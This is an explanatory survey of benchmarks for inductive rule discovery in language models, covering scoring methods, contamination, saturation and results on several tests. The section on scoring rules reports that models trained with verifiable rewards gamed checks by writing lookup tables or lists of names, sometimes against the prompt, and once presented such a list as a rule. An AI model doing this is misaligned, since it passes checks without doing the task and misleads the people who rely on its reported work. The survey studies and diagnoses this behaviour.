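An inductive problem is harder to score than a deductive one because it may have several right answers, while a deductive problem usually has one that can be written down in advance. Sometimes the right answers are the same rule in different forms, such as (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) for −1, 1, −1, 1, and a program that checks for an exact match with the answer key will reject one of them. Rules in English are harder still to score, because a wrong rule can share more words with the key than a right one does. If the key is "swap the first and last numbers", the wrong rule "swap the first and second numbers" shares most of its words, and the right rule "exchange the two ends of the list" shares few. Yet the usual scoring for DEER measures how closely the wording of a model's rule matches an expert's.

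In other cases the rules really do differ, because the examples fit more than one rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on 480 grid puzzles about simple ideas such as "above and below", and asked for the rule as well as the new grid. The models receive colours as numbers from 0 to 9, which are meant as arbitrary labels. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that occurred least often and chose the one with the second-lowest number. Its rule fit every example and produced the right grid. In another puzzle, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the numbers, and its rule fit every example but produced the wrong grid.

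It isn't obvious how to score Claude's rule, which produces the correct grid but is not the intended rule. Beger and colleagues classify such rules as "correct-unintended" rather than as mistakes. Whether a benchmark scores grids or rules affects how models compare with people. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right when it received them as text, against 73% for people, but even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

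An author can add examples until the rival rules fail, but this takes work. Batzoglou kept a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas and accepted a new world only if it eliminated at least one remaining rival. Even this doesn't guarantee that only the intended formula is left. In one version of the test, the model also sees worlds that its formula must not fit. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 82.5% of those problems, but its successful formulas gave the right labels in fewer than 8% of new worlds. A high score on this version shows that a model can find a formula that fits the examples, but it is weak evidence that the model found the intended one.

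Human scores don't show how often the examples leave the rule open, because rules that are hard to find also lower scores. On 100 list puzzles, people averaged 52% on unseen lists, according to figures in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025), and either cause could explain that average.

### Known rules and invented rules

Science is the obvious source of realistic problems, but the answers may already be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Ni and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to keep public tests taken from the web out of training data. In mathematics, an author can avoid this by writing new problems and keeping them private. That doesn't help when the answer is an established scientific rule. For example, an author might list facts about several plants and ask what they have in common.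 Even if the selection of facts is new, the rule is already in textbooks.

One remedy is to use recent discoveries. He and Chen describe a biomedical test with 2,700 pairs of background information and hypotheses from before January 2023 and 200 from after. A model whose training data ended in 2022 cannot have read the later pairs. But a model trained on text from 2025 may have read all of them, so the test becomes less reliable for newer models, and new pairs are scarce. Tests that compare a model's hypotheses with later papers rely on the same idea.

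The other remedy is to invent rules that have never been published, such as those behind a made-up text game, so that a model has to work them out. But these tests may measure only skill at puzzles. Batzoglou's worlds contain at most 12 objects, with two properties and two relations, and the paper makes no claim about logical reasoning in general. Scientists also use background knowledge to interpret their data, as people do when they learn that a series of numbers represents cholesterol levels. The text games of Zheng and colleagues probably test little of that knowledge, because the meaning of the words had minimal effect on the models' scores.

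Their results also give reason to doubt that skill at one puzzle carries over to another. The models were better at some of the eight tasks than others, and methods designed to improve induction helped with rules about the attributes of things but had no reliable effect on rules about procedures. If an improvement doesn't carry over from one part of a game to another, it would be rash to assume it carries over to chemistry.

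He and Chen note that tests whose rules are written in code or logic tend to be artificial, while there is no rigorous way to score realistic hypotheses written in ordinary language. They suggest building programming tasks from published research, and point to a test with 102 tasks from 44 papers. In that test, however, the model reads the paper and reproduces its analysis in code, so it doesn't have to discover the rule.

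### Why deduction came first

A computer can check some mathematical answers by comparing two numbers, and it can check a program by running it. These checks take almost no effort, and they serve for training as well as testing. According to Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, the dominant way to improve reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. Induction fits this method less well. Chen and colleagues say that ordinary reward models are poor at giving useful feedback when several answers are right.

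The preference for deduction is older than LLMs. Earlier AI systems stored knowledge as symbols and rules that people wrote by hand. That was enough for deduction, where a problem might have fewer than a hundred premises. Forming hypotheses about everyday life takes a vast amount of common-sense knowledge, and according to He and Chen, writing it all down took so much work that most projects were limited to toy problems.

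Deduction problems are also easier to produce in bulk. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) presents a test with 3.37 million questions about applying given rules, such as "entering a forest sets an entity on fire". A computer can choose some rules, apply them and record a conclusion that is certain to be right. It can also generate examples from a rule to test induction, but this guarantees only that the original rule fits the examples. Finding out which other rules fit them takes much more work.

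### Tests that wear out

Even a well-designed benchmark may not stay useful for long. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest level that any model has reached. They measure this with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the statistical uncertainty in the gap between them. If the gap is twice SE, S is 0.02. If the gap is half SE, S is 0.78, which is classed as high saturation.

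In a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, nearly half were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. Private test questions did not seem to prevent saturation, but only 4 of the benchmarks had them, so the evidence is thin. The sample covers benchmarks of all kinds, but the ARC puzzles, a well-known test of induction that François Chollet published in 2019, followed the same pattern. The best program in a 2024 contest solved about 54% of a private set. Soon afterwards, an early version of o3 solved 76% of another set at low effort and 88% at high effort. Replacing such a test takes a lot of work, because the author needs new rules that are not in the training data and examples that rule out competing rules.

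Stricter scoring can keep an old test useful for longer. *PotARCin* (2026) asked models to solve ARC puzzles by producing a grid and, among other tasks, writing the rule as a program and classifying examples. Their accuracy on the full task was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than on the grids alone. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might close part of that gap.

### Ways of scoring a rule

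Most of the 17 benchmarks compare the model's answer with a reference answer. This works for outputs such as "5, 2, 8, 6", which are either right or wrong, but rules need a more flexible grading method.

| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer and the author's answer | Rejects cos(nπ) if the key has (−1)ⁿ |
| Accuracy on unseen cases | Predicted and correct outputs for new inputs | A wrong rule passes if the new cases are too easy |
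| Logical equivalence | The proposed and hidden rules, in every possible case | Rejects a different rule that fits all the examples |
| Observation coverage | The rule's outputs and the examples shown | Accepts a stored copy of the examples |
| LLM judge | The meanings of the proposed and hidden rules | The judge can misread either one |

Logical equivalence is the strictest of these tests. It accepts only the right rule, in any form, which is fair only if the examples fit no other rule. It also cannot always be checked, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output.

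An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, can handle rules written in English. The judge in *Analysis of Error Sources* receives the true rule and the proposed one, and must print 1 if their meanings match exactly and 0 if they don't. But it isn't given the examples, so it should give 0 even to a rule that fits them all if that rule differs in meaning from the true one. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) avoids this problem by giving separate scores for matching the intended hypothesis and for explaining all the observations.

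Chen and colleagues propose observation coverage as a common measure for all 17 benchmarks. They would run each rule in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. The table shows the measure applied to the survey's four list examples and to a new list added as a check.

| Proposed rule | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 9 | 3, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 9, 8, 7, 0, 5, 3 | Coverage | New list: 6, 2, 8, 5 |
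|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the first and last elements | Right | Right | Right | Right | 4 of 4 | Right |
| Reverse the list | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | 2 of 4 | Wrong |
| Add one to the first element | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 of 4 | Wrong |
| Look the list up in a table of the four examples | Right | Right | Right | Right | 4 of 4 | No output |

Coverage gives partial credit, which helps a model revise its rule, but the amount depends on which examples are chosen. "Reverse the list" scores 2 of 4 only because two of the examples have no more than three numbers. If all four were that short, it would score 4 of 4.

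The stored table is a more serious problem because it has full coverage but contains no rule. If one of the four outputs contained a misprint, the table would reproduce it and still cover 4 of 4, while the true rule would cover only 3.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* reports that even strong models often wrote lookup tables for difficult sequences, although the prompt forbade it, so the researchers had to add a detector. Helff and colleagues found the same behaviour in puzzles where the model has to find a rule that distinguishes eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as having a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5 once presented the list as a rule, writing that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, gave 0 such answers at low reasoning effort,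 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Only the models trained with verifiable rewards gave these answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, gave none. To test the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model that differed only in the check used to reward them. One check tested whether each train in the puzzle got the right label, and the copy trained on it increasingly learned to pass without finding a rule. The other check renamed the trains first, which makes a list of names useless, and the copy trained on it did not learn to do this. This is good evidence that a weak check can teach a model to store examples. Weak checks may not be the only cause, since lookup tables were already common in the sequence tests of 2024.

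Renaming is an easy way to make unseen cases. In the list puzzle, one could add 10 to every number, so that the first example becomes 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 → 15, 12, 13, 14, 11. The swap rule still works, and the stored table has no entry for the new list. However, the contrived rule that swaps the largest and smallest numbers except in lists longer than five also still works, because adding 10 changes neither the order of the numbers nor the length of the list. Ruling it out requires a list with more than five numbers.

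A scorer can also penalise long answers. The stored table needs 36 numbers for four examples and grows with each new one, while the swap rule stays the same size. Batzoglou counts the symbols in each formula and reports how often a model succeeds with a formula at most 25 symbols longer than the intended one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each solved about 44% of the problems in the basic version of the test without this limit, but only 19.5% and 32.0% respectively with it.

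The penalty for long formulas is fair because they did much worse than short ones. On problems that some models had solved with a compact formula and others with a bloated one, the compact formulas gave the right labels in 86.9% of new worlds and the bloated ones in 12.5%. Problem difficulty can't explain the gap, because both kinds of formula came from the same problems.

A rule's length is still an imperfect guide to whether it is correct. Length depends on vocabulary, so in a language that has the word "grue", "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". A wrong rule can also be shorter than the right one, as "reverse the list" is shorter than "swap the first and last elements", so a length limit cannot replace testing rules on unseen cases.

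## Tests in which the model must find a hidden rule from given examples

Several rules can fit the same examples, so a hidden-rule test needs a standard for what counts as a right answer. Some tests include so many examples that only one rule fits. Others require the simplest rule that fits, or all the rules that fit. Some replace a familiar rule with an invented one to test whether a model follows the examples or its memory. Except for the ARC grid puzzles, most published scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

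### Enough examples to fix the rule

Hua and colleagues built InductionBench from functions that turn one string of letters into another. One function changes a into b whenever the letter before it is b, so "ba" becomes "bb" while "ab" stays the same. The model receives pairs of inputs and outputs and must write the shortest set of rules that produces them, in a notation where the rule above is "b ∘ a → b".

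Mathematicians sort such functions into a hierarchy of complexity, and InductionBench uses three classes from the bottom of it. In all three, the output for each letter depends on a window containing that letter and k − 1 neighbours. For input-local functions, the neighbours are the preceding input letters. The rule above then turns "baa" into "bba", because only the second letter follows a b. For left-output functions, the neighbours are the preceding output letters. The same rule then turns "baa" into "bbb", because the second letter has already become b when the rule reaches the third. Right-output functions work the same way but start from the right-hand end.

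The examples are guaranteed to identify the function because they show every possible window. With two letters and k = 2, identifying an input-local function takes only six strings.

| Input | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a | b | aa | ab | bb | bb |

These pairs show what happens to each letter after each possible neighbour, which determines the output for every longer string. Such a set is called a characteristic sample, and known algorithms can recover the function from it in time that grows only moderately with the sample's size.

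The guarantee holds only if the solver knows the class and the value of k. Otherwise, a rule such as "a becomes b after b, except in strings longer than ten letters" would fit the six pairs equally well. The prompt therefore states the class and k, which gives the model the inductive bias it needs. The model then has to check carefully which rule in the class fits the pairs.

Each answer gets three scores. Recall is the share of the true rules that the model found, and precision is the share of its proposed rules that are true. Compatibility, an all-or-nothing version of observation coverage, counts an answer as a success only if its rules reproduce every example. A model could achieve compatibility by writing a separate rule for each example, but its precision would then be very low.

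The table gives compatibility for input-local functions with four letters and three rules. The prompts contained twice the minimum number of examples.

| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt (approximate) | 40 | 170 | 680 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Each percentage comes from ten functions, so a 10-point difference is a single function, but the decline is clear. Part of the decline reflects incomplete answers, since o3-mini still found 73% of the true rules at k = 4. With five letters, k = 5 and four or five rules, o3-mini produced no compatible set in any of the three classes.

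A larger k makes the rules more complicated and the prompt much longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers lengthened some prompts by repeating the same examples and others by adding new ones. Repetition lowered compatibility somewhat, but new examples lowered it almost to zero once the prompt held four or five times the minimum. Stricter scoring can't explain this drop, because a set of input-local rules with the right window size that reproduces the characteristic sample will also reproduce all further examples. The models evidently failed to keep track of data that should have helped them.

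The models had to work in text, but one that could run code might solve most of these problems by implementing a known learning algorithm. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this and provide one version of the test that hides the class and k, and another that uses functions with no known reliable learning algorithm. The newest model they tested, o3-mini, dates from early 2025.

### The simplest hypothesis that fits

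InAbHyD, the benchmark in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, is named for inductive and abductive hypothesis discovery. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, the simpler explanation is better. Each problem describes an invented world with some of its facts missing, and the model must propose facts that would explain a set of observations. Here is one, without its irrelevant details:

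- **World:** David and Brian are sorples. Every sorple is a dropant. Every dropant is a gomper. Angela is a gomper.
- **Observations:** David, Brian and Angela are rainy.
- **Missing fact:** Every gomper is rainy.

The tests use nonsense words so that a model can't rely on facts about real animals. Some problems require abduction, which means inferring a fact that would explain the observations. For example, if all dalpists are brown, rainy and liquid, and Jerry is all three, the model should infer that Jerry is a dalpist.

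To measure simplicity, the researchers count how many times each proposed hypothesis serves as a premise in the proofs of the observations. They take the average over the proposed hypotheses and divide it by the same average for the missing facts:

q = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per missing fact)

If the proposal leaves any observation unexplained, q is 0. In the example, the missing fact explains three observations, so the denominator is 3.

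| Proposed hypotheses | Uses | Average | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gomper is rainy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Every sorple is rainy; Angela is rainy | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| David is rainy; Brian is rainy; Angela is rainy | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Every sorple is rainy | 2 | 2 | 0, since Angela is unexplained |

The first three proposals all have full observation coverage, so only q distinguishes them. The preference for a broad rule is consistent with the size principle from the number game, which favours the smallest set that contains the examples. Angela belongs to no category below "gomper", so the gompers are the smallest category that contains all three individuals. The researchers include an individual like Angela whenever the missing fact is a property of a category.

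The measure agrees fairly well with people's judgments. Three people with graduate degrees in science or engineering picked the best of three candidate hypotheses for each of 100 problems. The candidate with the highest q was the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length.

A problem's difficulty depends on the height of its tree of categories. These are the averages for problems with several missing facts:

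| Height | Facts given | Observations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 |

When one fact was missing from a tree of height 1, all seven models were more than 80% accurate. When several were missing, most models' accuracy fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height 4, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of the problems but seldom found the simplest explanation.

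GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, which OpenAI released in 2026, and o3 did consistently better than Llama3-70B, an older open model. In many of the shallow-world tests, the models' hypotheses explained the observations almost every time but were the simplest explanation noticeably less often. This gap persisted in deeper worlds.

Models made some logical errors, such as proposing "all mammals are cats" when the missing fact was "all cats are mammals". They also proposed redundant hypotheses, as when one model proposed that every gomper is rainy and then added that every dropant is rainy, which already followed. Models also restated observations as hypotheses and sometimes named things that were not in the problem.

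Eight worked examples helped at heights 3 and 4 when they came from equally deep worlds, but not significantly when they came from the simplest worlds. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such problems raised its accuracy by 11 points at height 1 but only 1.5 points at height 4.

In these worlds the simplest adequate hypothesis is always right, because the researchers built them that way. In a real case, David and Brian might be rainy because they are sorples, while Angela is rainy for an unrelated reason. A high score would show that a model can find the simplest explanation, which is useful, but not that it can tell when that explanation is wrong.

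### Every hypothesis that fits

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can list all the hypotheses that fit the examples, rather than choose among them. The problems are small enough for a computer to work out the complete list. In one kind of problem, the model sees a pattern of filled squares that shows stacks of blocks from above, and must say how high the stacks might be. No block may float, and there is a maximum height.

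Suppose that two squares are filled and that a stack can have up to three blocks. Each stack then has three possible heights, so 3 × 3 = 9 structures fit the view. The model gets as many attempts as there are structures. Imagine that it makes these nine proposals, with the height of the left stack first:

(1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1,1), (2,2), (1,2), (3,3), (2,2), and one structure with a floating block.

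Three measures describe the result.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Share of proposals that fit the observations | 8/9 = 89% |
| Uniqueness | Share of proposals that don't repeat an earlier one | 6/9 = 67% |
| Recovery | Share of all fitting hypotheses that the model found | 5/9 = 56% |

Uniqueness counts the proposal with the floating block because a wrong proposal can still be new, whereas recovery counts only proposals that are both valid and new. Here the model missed (1,3), (3,1), (2,3) and (3,2), so the only valid proposals it made with unequal stacks had heights of 1 and 2.

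A second kind of problem concerns causes. An experimenter disturbs one item in a network and records which others change. If disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing, the results fit both a network in which A affects C only through B and one in which A also affects C directly.

The best models of 2025 found nearly every hypothesis when the lists were short, but not when they were longer. The table shows recovery.

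| Model | 27 block structures | 125 block structures | 160 causal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 64.8% | 72.4% |
| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 57.7% |

On the two longer lists, every hypothesis the three models proposed was valid. The models missed others only because they repeated earlier proposals. An ordinary test, which asks for one answer that fits, would have given them a perfect score.

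The researchers explain the repetition with a formula for independent draws. If there are M valid hypotheses, the model makes N proposals, and it proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h), then

expected recovery = (1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ]

The term in square brackets is the chance that h comes up at least once. For the nine structures above, a model that picks each with equal probability would recover 65% of them in nine draws. If it instead picks two of them with a probability of 45% each, and the other seven share the remaining 10%, it would recover about 32%. Tripling the draws would raise this only to 47%.

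It is unclear how well this formula describes the experiment. The paper calls the proposals independent, but also says the model received its earlier proposals as input. Independent draws could hardly have recovered almost all of 27 structures in 27 attempts, so the models must have been able to avoid repeats. Random draws from 160 equally likely networks, with no memory of earlier draws, would recover 63% of them in 160 attempts. GPT-5 recovered 71%, which is better but disappointing for a model given its earlier proposals.

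In the hardest problems, the model proposes logical formulas that predict a trait in offspring from the same trait in the two parents. On the most difficult setting, GPT-5 recovered 48% of the formulas and GPT-4o 14%. These figures probably understate the models' ability, because the scoring program counts some equivalent formulas as separate hypotheses. It merges formulas that differ only in simple ways, such as "x and y" and "y and x", but it would count "x" and "x and (x or y)" separately, although they always give the same prediction. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different rules, so many of the formulas a model fails to list are rewordings of ones it has found. These rewordings could describe different biological mechanisms, as the researchers intend, but no observation of the trait could distinguish them.

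In a follow-up on these formulas, none of the seven models found a valid formula above a certain complexity. When the researchers asked for formulas of each complexity in turn, Grok-4 found 17% of the complex ones, but GPT-5's overall recovery fell from 38.5% to 30.8%. A preference for simple formulas lowers scores here, though it would raise them on InAbHyD. Neither making the models' choices more random nor allowing three times as many proposals consistently helped, and the extra proposals lowered Gemini's recovery by about 10 points.

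Chen and colleagues also used real measurements of yeast cells in which biologists had disabled one or two of six related genes. GPT-5 and Grok-4 listed every hypothesis that fit the data, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 listed none of them. This is a single case, but it suggests that the ability extends beyond artificial problems.

### Invented rules that conflict with known ones

The rules in these three benchmarks are new to the model and don't contradict anything it has learned. But scientists sometimes have to accept evidence against a familiar rule. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, using an altered genetic code as part of the SIRBench-V1 benchmark.

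Cells read the DNA for a protein three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for an amino acid or a stop signal. GCT, for example, stands for the amino acid alanine. Lin and colleagues shuffled these meanings, so that GCT might stand for tryptophan instead, and left only the start and stop signals unchanged. The model saw five DNA sequences with their translations and had to translate another, usually 200 to 450 letters long. The examples included every triplet needed for the translation, so a solver could work out the code by lining up each example with its translation. In a separate task, the model had to write out the table of triplets and their meanings.

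| Model | Translation, real code | Translation, invented code | Table, real code | Table, invented code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22% | 5% | 69% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 6% | 82% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 12% | 87% | 32% |

The steep drop shows that the models relied mainly on their memory of the real code. The scores for invented translation may be even weaker than they look. The original results for the 100 items are not whole numbers, so the scoring must have given partial credit, presumably for each amino acid. If so, guessing among the 20 amino acids would score about 5%, roughly what Claude and GPT-4.1 scored.

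Much of the difficulty lay in applying a long table to a long sequence, as well as in inducing the rule. GPT-4.1 could write out most of the real genetic code, but it translated only 21% correctly when the task used that code. The layout of the examples also affected its score. With the same total amount of DNA, it scored 37% with 64 short examples and 26% with four long ones.

Asking for an explicit rule and revising it helped little. After revision, Gemini's best translation rules scored 31% on the examples they came from but 11% on new sequences. Long written reasoning did not help either. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 27% without it and 3% with it on a related task, which was to find how one DNA sequence had been rearranged or altered to make another. On the biology tasks, Qwen3-8B often reached its recommended limit of about 32,000 tokens before finishing.

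SIRBench-V1 also has four chemistry tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction. They use real chemistry, so a good score may reflect remembered facts. The benchmark's overall average is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of induction. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, at 44%. All these scores date from 2025.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, tested models on videos with altered laws of physics. Their benchmark, InPhyRe, consists of computer-generated videos of colliding cubes, spheres and cylinders. In one set, an object that strikes a wall starts moving faster along the wall, which violates the conservation of momentum. The model sees a few example videos with questions and answers. It then gets the first frame of a new video and a question with four possible answers, such as what will happen to the object's speed along the wall. Each set has about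 2,000 videos, and the score is the share of correct choices.

The table gives results for three commercial models, each of which saw two examples. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Altered law | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object keeps its speed after hitting an equal one at rest | 5% | 17% | 71% |
| An object speeds up along a wall after hitting it | 32% | 34% | 98% |
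| Only red objects keep their speed in this way | 7% | 17% | 16% |
| Only red objects pass through others | 7% | 16% | 11% |

Gemini 2 Flash did well on some laws that applied to everything, but not on laws that applied only to red objects. Two examples may be too few to infer a rule with a condition, but the models' scores were often well below chance, which suggests that they were choosing a particular wrong answer, probably the one that ordinary physics would give.

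Some open models scored much higher. With three examples, Qwen2-VL was more than 90% accurate on nearly all the altered laws, though it may not have learned them from the videos. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated ones and kept the text, accuracy changed by less than one point in 86.8% of the combinations of model and law. The models could evidently work out the answer from the text, for instance by repeating that the speed increases if that was the answer to all three example questions.

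The researchers also removed the example questions and answers, and most models then did much worse. This is weaker evidence that the models ignored the videos, because the examples still included randomly chosen answer options, which could have misled them. The test with unrelated videos doesn't have this problem, and it shows that accuracy on new cases can be misleading when those cases have the same answers as the examples.

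InPhyRe covers only simple mechanics, and its commercial models are from 2025 or earlier.

### The ARC grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC puzzles from 2019, has the longest history of these tests. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, then must produce the output for a new input with every cell correct. In a typical puzzle, each input might contain several coloured shapes and the output might keep only the largest. If the largest shape were red in every example, "keep the red shape" would also fit, so the puzzle designer needs to vary the colours.

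People find the puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a yearly contest, two people who tried the private set of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle.

After an early version of o3 had largely solved such puzzles, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, announced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on March 24, 2025. To make sure people could still solve the puzzles, the organisers gave each one to between two and ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them solved. AI systems initially scored close to zero.

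| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025). ARC Prize (2025) published the next two scores and the costs per puzzle, $0.20 for the contest entry and $2.20 for Opus 4.5. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The last score comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports that four teams exceeded the 85% threshold for the grand prize. The contest uses its own private puzzles, and the winning entries can run offline, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of commercial models.

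This rise is strong evidence that AI systems can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples. The contest puzzles are private, so a system cannot have memorised their answers. In 2023, GPT-4 solved fewer than a fifth of a sample of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it answered directly, but such results did not prove that language models were incapable of this kind of induction.

It is less clear what the systems have learned. The puzzles are secret, but developers know their style and can practise on any number of similar ones. A system may have acquired an inductive bias that suits coloured grids, with a stock of likely operations such as moving, filling and reflecting shapes. Finding the right combination for each puzzle would still be induction, but the bias might be of little use on other tasks.

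Two winners of the 2025 paper awards show that a system can solve some ARC puzzles without general knowledge. ARC Prize gave first place to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model. It solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which came third, had no pretraining and used no data apart from the puzzle it was solving. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, and it solved about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. A moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence that a system can reason about anything else. Both systems' low scores on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that the harder set is a better test, although they don't show how the leading models solve it.

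The score also depends only on the output grid, so a score of 95.8% doesn't measure how often a model reached the right grid through a rule that the puzzle's author had not intended. Beger and colleagues found that this sometimes happens. The puzzles also don't test whether a model can recognise that its evidence is inconclusive, because the author tries to leave only one reasonable answer. A model could solve every ARC puzzle and still miss many of the alternative hypotheses it would need to find in HypoSpace.

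The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called success on the ARC tests "great and impressive" but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He suspected that the model would do best where a computer can verify the answers. A computer can verify the solution to a grid puzzle, but usually not a new scientific hypothesis.

The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores also suggests that results on the other benchmarks may be out of date. In May 2025, a score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 looked like evidence of a basic limitation, but 18 months later that limitation was gone. InductionBench's near-zero scores come from models released before May 2025, and the best models in the HypoSpace tables are from later that year. Newer models may no longer fail in the same ways, particularly on tasks that mainly require keeping track of details. Repetition in HypoSpace could persist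 longer, since training that rewards one correct answer does not reward finding a second.

In all these tests, the designer chooses the examples. ARC Prize's newest set, ARC-AGI-3, instead gives the solver unfamiliar games with no instructions, and it has to discover the rules by playing.

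## Tests in which the model chooses its own experiments

Someone who can choose which cases to test can look for one that would expose a mistaken guess, or waste every test on cases whose results they could have predicted. Since 1960, psychologists have studied how people make this choice, and several recent tests of language models build on their work.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

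Most students first guessed something narrower, such as "numbers increasing by two", and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. The answer was always yes, because numbers that increase by two also increase. A student could have kept testing such triples forever without discovering the mistake. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have revealed it, because the student would have expected a no and heard a yes.

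Expected information gain makes the difference precise. Suppose a player thinks that "increasing by two" and "increasing" are equally likely.

| Triple | Answer if the rule is "increasing by two" | Answer if the rule is "increasing" | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | No | 0 bits |
| 2, 4, 7 | No | Yes | 1 bit |

The second row shows that expecting a no isn't enough to tell the rules apart, since both exclude 6, 4, 2. A player who hasn't thought of a second rule can't do this calculation, but Wason pointed out that they can instead take a triple that got a yes and change it slightly so that it breaks their own rule.

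Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried 8 triples on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who first announced a wrong rule (one student never announced a rule). Ten more got it right on their second announcement, once they knew their first was wrong. But after more than half of the rejected announcements, the next triple still fit the rejected rule. One student, who gave up after 45 minutes, announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. When Wason rejected this, she tried three more triples and announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule in other words.

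The first guess, "increasing by two", was reasonable. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, 96 triples increase by two and 161,700 increase. If someone had drawn 2, 4, 6 at random from the triples that follow the rule, then by the size principle it would be about 1,700 times more likely under "increasing by two" than under "increasing". But Wason had chosen the example to suggest rules that were too narrow.

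### When a confirming test is the right one

Psychologists came to call the students' habit confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that this name conflates using positive tests with seeking confirmation. A positive test examines a case where the hypothesis predicts a yes, and a negative test examines one where it predicts a no. Either kind can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The following example shows this for a player who guesses "increasing by two".

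| True rule | The guess is | A positive test that refutes it | A negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Too narrow | None | 2, 4, 7 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 | None |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Increasing by two | Right | None | None |

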